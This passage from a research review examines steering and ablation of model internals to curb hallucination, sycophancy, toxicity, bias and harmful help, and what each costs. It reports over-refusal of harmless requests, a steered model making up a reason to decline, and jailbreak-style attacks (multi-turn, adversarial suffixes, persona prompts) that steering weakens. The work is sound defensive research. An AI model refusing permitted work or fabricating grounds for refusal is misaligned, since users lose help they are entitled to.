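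It is less clear that models normally rely on these features. The Anthropic interventions had to be large compared with the features' ordinary activity, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline a question about Jordan. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) retested Ferrando and colleagues' unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B. The original steering method raised the share of unknown-entity questions that the model declined from 33% to 79%. When they changed the feature only at the entity's last token, setting it near the top of its natural range raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Setting it to the far higher value that the original steering reaches raised the share by 12 points. The strong effect therefore depends on pushing the model into states it doesn't normally enter. Any right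 answers lost may be due to the size of the push, and would be weak evidence of how many a gentler method would lose.

### An invented example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. An intervention then makes it withhold 24 of the 30 wrong answers and 7 of the right ones. It now answers 69 questions and gets 63 right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers has risen from 70% to 91%, but it gives 7 fewer correct answers.

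The number of correct answers lost depends on how well the intervention separates questions the model can get right from those it can't. In every row below except the first, the model withholds the same 24 wrong answers, so those rows show how many correct answers are lost at equal suppression. All the numbers are invented.

| Separation | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Right answers left | Accuracy among answered |
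| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70% |
| Perfect | 24 | 0 | 70 | 92% |
| Good | 24 | 7 | 63 | 91% |
| Poor | 24 | 35 | 35 | 85% |
| None (random) | 24 | 56 | 14 | 70% |

Accuracy among answered questions is nearly the same whether separation is perfect or only good, and even with poor separation it looks like a large improvement on 70%. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) gives a more extreme case. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first has a far lower hallucination rate, but it gives about 5 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with 72 for the second. The paper therefore recommends reporting coverage (the share of questions answered) separately from risk (the error rate among them).

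The loss also depends on how accurate the model was before the intervention. The intervention with good separation withholds 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. At those rates, a stronger model that gets 95 questions right and 5 wrong would withhold 4 wrong answers and about 10 right ones. It would lose more than two right answers for every error prevented, even though the signal is as good as before.

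### Counting the lost answers

Researchers can greatly change how often a model declines to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B declined 66.5% of questions when steered to one extreme along a confidence direction and 7.0% when steered to the other. It is harder to make the model decline only the questions it would get wrong.

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, report right, wrong and declined answers separately. They found a direction that controls how much doubt a model expresses. They estimated how unsure the model really was by sampling several answers to each question and checking whether they agreed in meaning, then steered the expressed doubt to match that estimate. The table gives averages over three sets of short factual questions.

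| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged | 48.5% | 32.4% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, steered | 46.4% | 25.7% | 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B, unchanged | 45.3% | 46.9% | 7.8% |
| Mistral 7B, steered | 43.4% | 35.4% | 21.2% |

Llama lost about one right answer for every three errors it avoided, and Mistral lost one for every six. These are fairly good rates, but both models still have high error rates. Ji and colleagues' headline result is a relative reduction of about 30% in confident hallucinations, which excludes wrong answers that begin with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but".

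Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested which errors steering removes in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They gave three models 4,000 questions from PopQA, another set of short factual questions, and allowed them to reply "I don't know". Each model gave one main answer and five sampled ones. If none of the six was right, Sadeghi and Becker called the error uncertain when at most two samples repeated the main answer, and confident when at least four did. They then steered the models towards "unknown" on every question, using the difference in means between questions with and without a right answer among the six. The control was a random direction, applied at a strength that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

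| Increase in share declined (percentage points) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertain errors | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Confident errors | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Right answers | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |

In Gemma, this withheld only 5 of 644 right answers, along with about 70 errors from the two groups. In Llama, it withheld about 90 such errors and, based on Sadeghi and Becker's rounded figures, between 30 and 60 right answers. The models declined 57% to 78% of the questions before any steering, so many of the easiest cases were probably already gone.

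Confident errors are much harder to remove. Llama withheld a slightly larger share of its right answers than of its confident errors, and the other two models withheld both at nearly the same rate. Stronger steering would probably not help, because a direction that affects both groups alike can't remove confident errors without removing a similar share of right answers. Steering also rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one. Even when a right answer had appeared among the samples, steering produced a correction in 3% to 11% of cases, compared with 6% to 9% for the random direction.

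Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, show how large the loss can be when steering has no such restraint. They built a direction from unanswerable questions: reading questions with the relevant information missing, unsolvable mathematics problems, and questions with false premises. They applied it at every token, at a strength chosen to produce nearly as much abstention as possible. The same three model families declined 88% to 93% of the answerable TriviaQA questions they had answered before steering. Some of those earlier answers were wrong, so this isn't exactly the share of correct answers lost, but the steering clearly didn't distinguish questions the models could answer from those they couldn't.

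Some of these refusals contained false statements. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, the steered Gemma replied that it was a trick question and that neither man had children. Lim and colleagues' judge records abstentions separately from attempts to answer, so a reply like this can count as an abstention even though its reason for declining is made up.

### When the model has the information but doesn't use it

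Separation might be poor because the model has no information about which questions it can answer, or because the intervention doesn't use the information the model has. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, provide good evidence for the second explanation. In ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, they compared the model's score for the most likely first word of an answer with its score for the most likely opening of a phrase like "I don't know". They then looked for attention heads and feed-forward blocks that shifted the balance between the two scores. Around 5% of these components mattered in a typical model.

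Amplifying the parts that favour abstention reduced the share of unanswerable questions that models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions they declined by nearly as much, from 32.0% to 41.5%. Nguyen and colleagues then left the parts unchanged and trained a small classifier to decide, based on their contributions, whether the model should answer. This reduced the share of answerable questions declined from 32.0% to 12.7% and raised the average accuracy of the decisions from 69.2% to 81.4%. If half of the test questions were answerable, these figures imply that the share of unanswerable questions answered also fell, to about 25%.

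So most of the over-refusal under amplification came from the method. The classifier had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, but it still did well on two sets of questions it hadn't been trained on. A bigger limitation is that "answerable" here means only that the question has an answer. The model might still have got it wrong, so a false abstention doesn't always mean losing a correct answer.

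Nguyen and colleagues also removed the parts that favour answering, and the models unexpectedly declined less often. Switches from declining to answering were more common than the reverse, at 31.7% against 3.4%. These parts promote answering most strongly when the question has an answer, so removing them destroys much of the information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions. The models' AUROC for telling the two apart fell by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 when the same number of random parts were removed. Suppressing a part that promotes unsupported answers can therefore lead a model to give more of them.

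Even a signal that detects fabrication perfectly may be hard to use for steering. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a direction separated real from invented entities without error, yet steering along it made fabrication worse. The paper attributes this to a mechanism that copies the entity's name into the output and overrides the signal of doubt. A different direction controlled refusal but was a weak detector. This suggests using one signal to decide when to intervene and another to steer. Sadeghi and Becker tried this by steering only on questions that their probe flagged. At the same loss of right answers, this made Qwen withhold 25% more of its uncertain errors, compared with 12% when they steered on every question. The improvement was smaller in Llama (29% against 25%) and Gemma (17% against 15%).

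### How much caution is too much?

Models that decline more questions don't always answer fewer correctly. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about a wide range of entities, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8% of the entities correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined most of the remaining questions and Gemma tried to answer nearly all of them. But Llama may have been able to answer some of the questions it declined. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 Mini each declined about half the questions, and the benchmark doesn't measure how many of those they would have got right.

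Measuring this requires answers to the questions that models decline. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gets them for models trained to abstain, which earned 1 point in training for a right answer, 0 for declining and −λ for a wrong answer. A version with λ = 0, which almost never abstains, attempted the MATH competition problems that the others had declined. It solved a third of those declined by the λ = 1 model and 75.2% of those declined by the λ = 10 model, which had declined about a third of all the problems.

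If wrong answers are penalized heavily enough, a model can score better by giving up three right answers to avoid one wrong one. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ, and declining scores 0. If a model has probability p of being right, answering scores p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 50% for λ = 1 and 91% for λ = 10, so with λ = 10, a model should decline a problem it has a 75% chance of solving. This may be reasonable for drug doses, where a wrong answer could easily be ten times as bad as a right one is good, but it would make a model annoying to use for pub trivia.

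## What happens when sycophancy-linked heads and neurons are suppressed?

A model may give a right answer and then abandon it when the user objects. Researchers have reduced this behaviour by steering a few attention heads or zeroing as few as 20 neurons, but this could also make the model keep a wrong answer when the user correctly objects. The studies that located these heads and neurons mostly did not test for this directly. Other researchers did, and their results ranged from no loss to a drop of more than 50 percentage points in how often a model accepts good evidence.

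### The usual test

In the usual test, which Gao and colleagues used for the H-Neurons, the user asks "Are you sure?" and the sycophancy rate is the share of right answers that the model then changes to wrong ones. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) ran this test on TruthfulQA in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. Gemma 3 4B kept a right answer on 31% of questions and switched from right to wrong on 21%, so its sycophancy rate was about 21/52, or 40%. It stayed wrong on 36% and corrected a wrong answer on 11%. The sycophancy rate leaves out these corrections, which a user would want.

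Researchers also use "sycophancy" for flattery, such as praising mediocre work, and for biased feedback, where the model judges the same essay more kindly if the user claims to have written it. Neither involves changing an answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) has a judge give a single score from 0 to 100 that covers flattery, wrong agreement and giving in to pressure. That score could fall because the model flatters less, even if it gives in on facts as often as before. A model can also keep flattering the user without giving in. After Genadi and colleagues steered Gemma, one reply still began "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies" and then repeated the right answer.

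### Steering attention heads

In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024), Wei Chen and colleagues found a small share of attention heads that strongly affected whether a model gave in to the user. Fine-tuning only those heads reduced sycophancy with little or no loss of general ability, whereas ordinary fine-tuning caused some loss. But fine-tuning changes what the heads do rather than suppressing them, so we can't infer the effects of suppression from this result.

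Genadi and colleagues steered activations without changing the model's weights. They first trained probes to predict from the activations whether the model's second answer would be sycophantic. In Gemma, the best probe on the residual stream was 99.6% accurate, and the best on a feed-forward layer 97.3%. Among the attention heads, only a small group in the middle layers gave accurate probes. They then steered each site with Li and colleagues' formula, but took the direction from the probe's weights instead of a difference in means. A negative strength α pushes the model away from sycophancy. The table gives the sycophancy rate and the accuracy of the second answer.

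| Site steered | Gemma 3 4B, sycophancy | Gemma 3 4B, second answer | Llama 3.2 3B, sycophancy | Llama 3.2 3B, second answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.7% | 42.6% | 51.7% | 37.2% |
| Attention heads | 34.4% | 53.6% | 25.0% | 49.3% |
| Feed-forward | 43.9% | 39.6% | 44.4% | 39.8% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 46.9% | 44.2% | 39.0% |
| Heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% | 42.7% | 39.0% |

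Intervening on the heads worked best in both models, even though probes on the other sites were highly accurate. In Llama, a random direction lowered the sycophancy rate by 9 points, so only about two thirds of the 26.7-point drop is specific to the probe's direction.

The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If the set was that size, Gemma switched away from 35 of 86 right answers without steering and 31 of 90 with the heads steered, a difference that could easily be chance. Llama's switches fell from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, which is very unlikely to be chance. Steering helped less in other tests. On questions from MMLU and ARC (a set of school science questions), it lowered the sycophancy rate by 0.9 to 7.6 points. On a different split of TruthfulQA with a different judge, it raised Llama's second-answer accuracy by 3.6 points, compared with 12.1 in the main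 test.

When Genadi and colleagues steered the heads, first-answer accuracy barely changed (52.4% to 54.8% in Gemma and 51.8% to 51.2% in Llama), so there is no sign that the models lost factual knowledge. Steering feed-forward layers could be much more damaging. When they steered four of these layers in Llama at once, first-answer accuracy fell to 41.5% and second answers got slightly worse. Steering several layers also often produced repetitive or incoherent text. Genadi and colleagues left the effects on writing style and other kinds of behaviour to later work.

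The heads with the most accurate probes attend mainly to the user's objection and to the model's own apology. Steering them may therefore weaken the objection's influence on the next answer. The same heads might also carry valid corrections, so steering could weaken the influence of those too.

Genadi and colleagues report switches from wrong to right only for the unsteered model, but we can work out the rest, since

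right second answers = right answers kept + wrong answers corrected

On the 164 questions, the unsteered Gemma gave 70 right second answers. Of these, 51 were right answers it had kept, so it corrected 19 of its 78 wrong first answers. After head steering, it corrected 29 of 74. Llama corrected 20 of 79 before steering and 18 of 80 after. Steering didn't make either model noticeably less likely to correct a mistake, and more than half of Gemma's gain in second-answer accuracy came from extra corrections. However, the user in this test only expresses doubt, so we can't tell whether either model would accept a correction that contained a new fact.

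### Ablating neurons in Qwen

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, looked for feed-forward neurons instead. They gave the model pairs of prompts, one with a true premise and one with a false one, and compared its scores for "No" and "Yes" as the first word of the reply. Each neuron's importance is

importance = c × Δa

where c is how much one unit of the neuron's activation raises "No" relative to "Yes", and Δa is how much the activation changes between the two prompts. If a neuron has c = 0.5 and its activation rises by 2 when the premise is false, its importance is 1.

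They then tested pushback on 30 factual questions. After a right answer, the user asked "Are you sure?" and suggested a wrong one. The unchanged Qwen3.5 2B gave in on 11 questions (36.7%), and after they zeroed 20 neurons it gave in on none. In the larger Qwen3 4B, zeroing 50 neurons reduced the number from 18 (60%) to 5 (16.7%).

These reductions are too large to be chance, but their size is uncertain. A result of 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, and 5 out of 30 is compatible with a rate from about 7% to 34%. A test this small is even worse at finding side effects. If the ablation ruined one reply in 50, there would be a 55% chance of seeing no ruined replies in 30.

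The main evidence on other abilities shows that suppression made a model worse at correcting false claims. Liu and colleagues gave the 2B model 200 prompts that each stated a misconception from TruthfulQA. The unchanged model corrected 51.5% of them. With just 10 neurons zeroed, it corrected none. Agreeing with a user's misconception is also a form of sycophancy, so the ablation seems to have replaced one form with another. Doubling the activations of the 10 neurons raised the correction rate to 88% in the 2B model and from 49% to 63% in the 4B model. Multiplying them by five made the text less coherent.

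Liu and colleagues explain both results by saying that the neurons drive second-guessing, which leads the model to correct a falsehood the user states at the start but to doubt itself when the user objects to a right answer. If so, doubling the activations should also make the model give in more often under pushback.

A simpler explanation is that the ablation makes the model more likely to begin its replies with "Yes". After all, the neurons were selected for their effect on "No" relative to "Yes". Beginning with "Yes" means defending its answer when the user asks "Are you sure?", but accepting an error when the user says that London is the capital of France and adds "right?". The ablated 2B model answered the first question with phrases like "Yes, I am absolutely sure". It also answered the second with "Yes", but went on to say that the capital is Paris. It had evidently kept the fact,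 so a score based on how the reply opens would overstate the damage.

Asking "Did you make a mistake?" could separate the two explanations, since "Yes" would then mean giving in. *Don't Blame The Preferences* uses a similar check for steering, repeating a two-option test with the order of the options reversed to separate sycophancy from a general tendency to choose "Agree".

### Backup heads and shared heads

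Attention heads, like neurons, can be redundant. If either of two heads can carry information about the user's objection to the model's answer, removing one changes nothing, but removing both has a large effect. Researchers who test heads one at a time would therefore miss both.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, looked for such interactions in Gemma 2 9B. They had the model role-play people in 948 socially awkward situations, with system prompts for three kinds of sycophantic character: one who agrees out of warmth, one who wants approval, and one who fears conflict. They then zeroed heads and measured the change in the model's next-token predictions with KL divergence, which is 0 when the predictions stay the same.

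Of the 96 heads tested, 26 mattered at least 1.5 times as much for the warm character as for the other two. No head was specific to either of the others. Heads 10 and 11 in layer 22 had similar effects on all three characters. Intervening on these two heads would probably affect every kind of sycophancy studied, and perhaps role-play in general, because head 10 attends more to the character's description whenever the character is sycophantic.

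The table compares the effects of removing heads separately and together, for the warm character.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate effects | Effect of removing them together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 22, heads 9 and 3 | 0.018 | 0.032 |
| Layer 22, heads 10 and 11 | 0.019 | 0.004 |
| Six highest-priority heads | 0.032 | 0.006 |
| Ten highest-priority heads | 0.072 | 0.070 |

Jain and colleagues describe heads 10 and 11 as backups for each other because removing both does less than the separate effects would suggest, but heads 9 and 3 fit the usual idea of backups better. If either head in a pair could do the job alone, removing one should have a small effect and removing both a large one. For heads 10 and 11, removing both has a smaller effect than removing the more important head alone, which must account for at least half of the separate effects' total of 0.019. Removing the second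 head must therefore have undone some of the change from removing the first, perhaps because the two push predictions in opposite directions.

We can't predict the effect of removing a group of heads by adding up the results of testing each head alone. Removing ten heads instead of six made the joint effect about twelve times as large, but it was still only 1.6% to 4.4% of the effect of removing a whole layer's output, depending on the character. So the behaviour seems to be widely distributed, at least in role-play. Changing the model's predictions also doesn't necessarily make it less sycophantic, and Jain and colleagues did not test whether it abandoned fewer right answers.

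### When the user is right

Low sycophancy is easy to achieve with steering. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that sycophancy fell in all 30 configurations it tested, ending within a narrow range regardless of the starting rate. It interprets this as a broad suppression of deference to authority. But we would want a model to listen to some authorities, such as a doctor who corrects it about a drug. Liu and colleagues' pushback test included only cases where the model's first answer was right, and Jain and colleagues did not score factual answers, so neither study shows whether a user could still correct a mistake.

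Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested whether training a model to resist pressure also makes it less likely to accept evidence that its answer is wrong. They used four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. If a model's first answer was right, the user disputed it without giving a reason, and if it was wrong, the model received text supporting the right answer, presented either as a reference note or as the user's own opinion. They then trained the models to resist pressure, using pairs of better and worse replies. The trained models gave in less in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. In 9 of those 12, they also accepted the evidence less often in at least one of the two presentations, though some of the drops were only a point or two.

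They also trained models on examples of both skills together. The table shows the percentage-point changes in Llama 3.1 8B when the evidence came as a note. In EX-FEVER, the model checks factual claims, and in AQuA, it solves mathematics word problems.

| Dataset | Resistance only: gives in | Resistance only: accepts evidence | Both skills: gives in | Both skills: accepts evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
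| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On EX-FEVER, the model trained only to resist pressure lost more than 50 points, while the model trained on both skills lost nothing and kept most of the reduction in sycophancy. So nearly all of that loss came from the choice of training examples. On AQuA, however, the combined training made the model give in more. Qwen3 8B gave in only 17% of the time before resistance training, which made it worse on all four datasets.

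Ma and colleagues suspect that giving in and accepting evidence rely on some of the same mechanisms. They ranked each model's neurons by their influence on each behaviour, and on TruthfulQA the two top-50 lists shared 32 to 45 neurons, depending on the model. The steering directions for the two behaviours had a cosine of about 0.6. However, they computed both directions by subtracting the activations of a conversation with no second message, so some of the similarity may reflect only the presence of a second message. Subtracting the activations of a conversation with a neutral second message, such as a request to repeat the answer, would remove this problem.

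They also tried steering after removing from each direction the part it shared with the other. On TruthfulQA, 10 of 36 settings then improved acceptance of both forms of evidence without making the model give in more, up from 5. The best result for Llama 3.1 8B came from steering attention heads, which lowered the rate of giving in by 9.4 points and raised acceptance of notes by 4.5. This is encouraging, but they picked the best setting after seeing the results.

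Steering may also make a model reject true statements that it would normally accept. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, steered Llama 3 8B along the difference in means between disagreeing and agreeing. Before steering, the model, prompted to act as a friend in a casual chat, agreed 93% of the time on topics where it would accept either side, such as whether cats or dogs are better. Steering reduced this to 9%, but it also reduced agreement with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 20%.

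With a neutral prompt, the unsteered model accepted only 5% of the opinions it had accepted when prompted to act as a friend, so there was almost no sycophancy to suppress. Steering at half the strength still lowered its agreement with the established facts from 100% to 70%. Buchan tested only one model and six topics of this kind, so the exact figures may not apply to other models or topics, but they show that a fixed intervention can do harm in conversations where it isn't needed.

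Buchan's direction mixes sycophantic agreement with agreement in general, which may be why it did so much damage. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) built separate directions for the two, and steering along the sycophantic one left genuine agreement almost unchanged. This is weak evidence, though, because only 6.2% of the model's outputs correctly agreed with true claims before steering, which left little room for a drop.

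Kelkar and colleagues tried steering with different directions, based on personas that doubt or scrutinise claims. According to *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), these directions achieved 68% to 98% of the reduction in sycophancy that came from steering against it directly, and the model stayed accurate when the user was right. If this holds up in other models, much of the tendency to reject valid corrections comes from the choice of direction, and researchers could avoid it while keeping most of the reduction in sycophancy.

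## What does it cost to suppress toxic, biased or dangerous output?

Researchers have halved the toxicity of models' text and nearly removed some kinds of hiring bias, with small drops in standard test scores. Making models refuse dangerous requests has often had worse side effects. In one experiment, the strongest setting nearly halved the model's MMLU score and made it refuse two thirds of harmless requests. As with sycophancy, the side effects depended heavily on which feature or direction the researchers chose and how strongly they adjusted it.

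### Toxic text

Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, looked for toxic neurons by treating each feed-forward neuron as a detector. They gave the model 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments from Wikipedia, recorded the neuron's strongest response to each, and computed its AUROC for telling the two kinds apart. They then multiplied the response of every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 by

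α = 1 − 2 × (AUROC − 0.5)

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.6 keeps 80% of its response, and a perfect detector keeps none.

Each model continued 5,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence beginnings from the web, and a classifier scored the results for toxicity. A comparison method zeroed the most toxic neurons, with the number chosen separately for each model. The table gives perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five tests of common sense and factual knowledge.

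| Model | Intervention | Toxicity | Perplexity | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.380 | 6.24 | 57.2% |
| | Damping | 0.173 | 6.96 | 57.2% |
| | Zeroing | 0.103 | 6.78 | 56.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 0.379 | 5.98 | 53.1% |
| | Damping | 0.218 | 7.96 | 52.9% |
| | Zeroing | 0.131 | 7.92 | 48.9% |
| MPT 7B | None | 0.333 | 5.98 | 47.9% |
| | Damping | 0.187 | 6.32 | 46.6% |
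| | Zeroing | 0.290 | 6.04 | 48.2% |

In the main result, damping reduced Mistral's toxicity 2.2-fold and raised its perplexity by 0.72. But zeroing reduced Mistral's toxicity 3.7-fold with a smaller increase in perplexity, so some of the fluency lost with damping was due to the method rather than to the reduction in toxicity. In Llama 2, zeroing lowered accuracy by about 4 points, and in MPT it barely reduced toxicity. Mistral and Llama 2 have a newer type of feed-forward layer than MPT, which may partly explain the different results.

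Zeroing also needs careful tuning. When Suau and colleagues zeroed every MPT neuron with an AUROC above 0.5, perplexity rose above 1,000. Damping random neurons raised perplexity but hardly changed toxicity, so the reduction in toxicity depends on which neurons they chose.

Perplexity on Wikipedia text doesn't measure how well a model processes abusive language. On toxic comments, damping raised perplexity by a median of 193. Suau and colleagues count this as a success because the model now assigns toxic text a very low probability. It could be a drawback for a content moderator who needs the model to read abusive messages, although high perplexity doesn't prove the model can no longer recognise abuse.

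More recently, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is necessary to intervene at every token in *A Coin Flip Per Token*. They built a single steering direction from the ten sparse autoencoder features that best distinguished toxic prompts from milder ones, then applied it to each token with probability p. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. In Gemma 2 2B, the average toxicity score fell by 0.237 with p = 0.5 and by 0.263 with p = 0.9. Perplexity and repetition in Gemma rose with the share of tokens steered.

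Steering seems to reduce toxicity most when applied to the first tokens. When Eshraghi and colleagues steered the first 32 tokens of each text with 90% probability, toxicity fell by 0.230. This steered 27% of all tokens, while steering a random 29% reduced toxicity by only 0.193. Extending the window to 64 tokens reduced it by 0.232.

They also added three safeguards for fluency: restoring the residual stream's original length after steering, limiting how far it can extend along the steering direction, and penalising repeated words. Together these lowered Gemma's perplexity from about 82 to 30 and cut repetition by about two thirds. But a repetition penalty would reduce repetition even without steering. This comparison also didn't include toxicity, so the safeguards may have made steering less effective at reducing it.

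A small change in wording can greatly lower the toxicity score. In one example from Eshraghi and colleagues, the unsteered model continued a chat log with a profane complaint about being depressed. With steering, it wrote "im so tired of this" instead, and the score fell from 0.17 to below 0.0001. They ran no knowledge tests, so the smaller losses they report are only in fluency.

Other methods have produced similar trade-offs. *CausalDetox* (2026) intervenes on attention heads and reports that moderate-strength interventions reduced toxicity while perplexity and fluency stayed stable. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) changed activations in the last layer and found a moderate loss of fluency in larger models.

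### Social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 sparse autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social bias or politics. The researchers added a multiple of each feature's direction to the residual stream. This multiple, the steering factor, ranged from −20 to 20. MMLU accuracy changed little between −5 and 5 and fell steeply outside that range, in some cases until the model was unusable. Results were similar on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions.

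The range was the same for all 29 features. *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus et al., 2024) lists them, and they include features for Asian food and American history as well as for racism and sexism. If steering such different features begins to do damage at the same strength, the damage probably comes from the strength of the steering and not from a link between bias and knowledge.

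Some features reduced bias within this range, as measured by BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes. Raising a feature for multiple perspectives to a factor of 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, without changing accuracy on BBQ. A neutrality feature lowered bias in all nine categories but slightly reduced accuracy.

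Other features also changed biases they weren't supposed to affect. Moving a "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 raised gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. An anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration raised it by only 3.9%. So here too, knowing when a feature is active was not enough to predict what steering it would do.

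Steering changed the model's writing even within the range where MMLU scores stayed flat. Durmus et al. asked the model to complete a sentence about a nurse. Without steering, it wrote several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". With the gender bias awareness feature at 5, it wrote one completion with "she" and added that nursing has historically been a female profession. At 12, it rambled about elementary school teachers.

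*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), a later study with one author at Anthropic, measured bias in open models' hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks gave the models real CVs with names that suggested different races and genders. When the prompt included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates, even though the prompt told the model not to discriminate.

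Karvonen and Marks found directions for race and gender using a version of the difference in means, scaled by how much each activation usually varies. They then moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups:

h becomes h − (h·v − m)v

Here v is the direction and m is halfway between the two groups' average values along it. If one group averages 5 and the other 3, every token's value is set to 4. Projecting the direction out would set every value to 0, far from either group's average. In early tests, projecting the directions out left Gemma 3 unable to give valid answers.

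Moving activations to the midpoint reduced the gap in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every case, and usually below 1. MMLU scores fell by less than 0.5% in Gemma 2 and Mistral 24B and by 1% to 3.7% in the Gemma 3 models. The average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8% in settings that had shown no bias, so the models did not become fairer just by rejecting everyone. The breakdown in Gemma 3 was therefore due to the method. But a general assistant sometimes needs to use information about a person's sex, for example to answer a medical question, and an average MMLU score might not show whether it still can.

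### Dangerous requests

To reduce help with dangerous requests, researchers often amplify a part linked to refusal instead of suppressing one linked to harm. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) did this in Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. The researchers collected the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of a single refusal, set each one to a high value, and kept the feature that most increased refusals of unsafe requests. They then held its activation at a constant value while the model ran. The refusal rates below are for Wild Guard, a test with both harmful and harmless requests.

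| Feature value | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

At the higher value of 10, refusals rose slightly more for harmless requests than for harmful ones. That value also reduced the success rate of attacks spread over several turns of conversation from 55.9% to 32.6%.

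The steered model scored lower on the benchmarks because it made mistakes, not because it refused to answer. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in its benchmark answers, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other.

They repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with two refusal features. At the settings below, both features produced the same refusal rate for harmful requests, so they can be compared at equal suppression.

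| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 59.8% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| Feature 22992 at 2.5 | 76.5% | 7.9% | 62.0% | 38.9% |
| Feature 28305 at 2.0 | 76.5% | 8.5% | 63.4% | 76.6% |

Using one feature lowered the GSM8K score by 40 points and using the other lowered it by 2, so nearly all of the larger loss came from the choice of feature. Even with the better feature, raising its value from 2 to 3 increased refusals of harmful requests by another 5.7 points but lowered the GSM8K score from 76.6% to 7.1%.

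Much less steering can weaken some attacks. O'Brien and colleagues held two of Phi-3's refusal features at a value of 4 and tested them against attacks that add a computer-generated string of text to the request. The attacks' success rate fell from 53.8% to 13.0%, while MMLU accuracy fell by 3 points and GSM8K accuracy rose by 2 points.

The choice of direction has also mattered in larger models. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used activation capping to defend Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B against attacks that assign the model a persona. This method changes an activation only when it passes a set limit along a chosen direction. Capping along the main direction of variation between roles damaged capabilities more and prevented fewer harmful replies than capping along a direction for the model's default assistant persona.

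Over-refusal was almost the same for the two Llama features, and the percentages understate its effect because most requests are harmless. If 1 in 100 requests were harmful, the better Llama feature would make the model refuse about 17 more harmful requests and 535 more harmless ones out of every 10,000. The increase in refused harmless requests would probably be smaller in practice, since some of Wild Guard's harmless prompts imitate attacks, but it could still easily exceed the increase in refused harmful ones.

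### Refusals and broken replies

In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) adapted O'Brien and colleagues' method to Qwen3.5 4B and counted refusals and broken text separately. They used 900 harmful requests plausibly disguised as harmless ones, such as a question about money laundering presented as a request for advice on crowdfunding a film.

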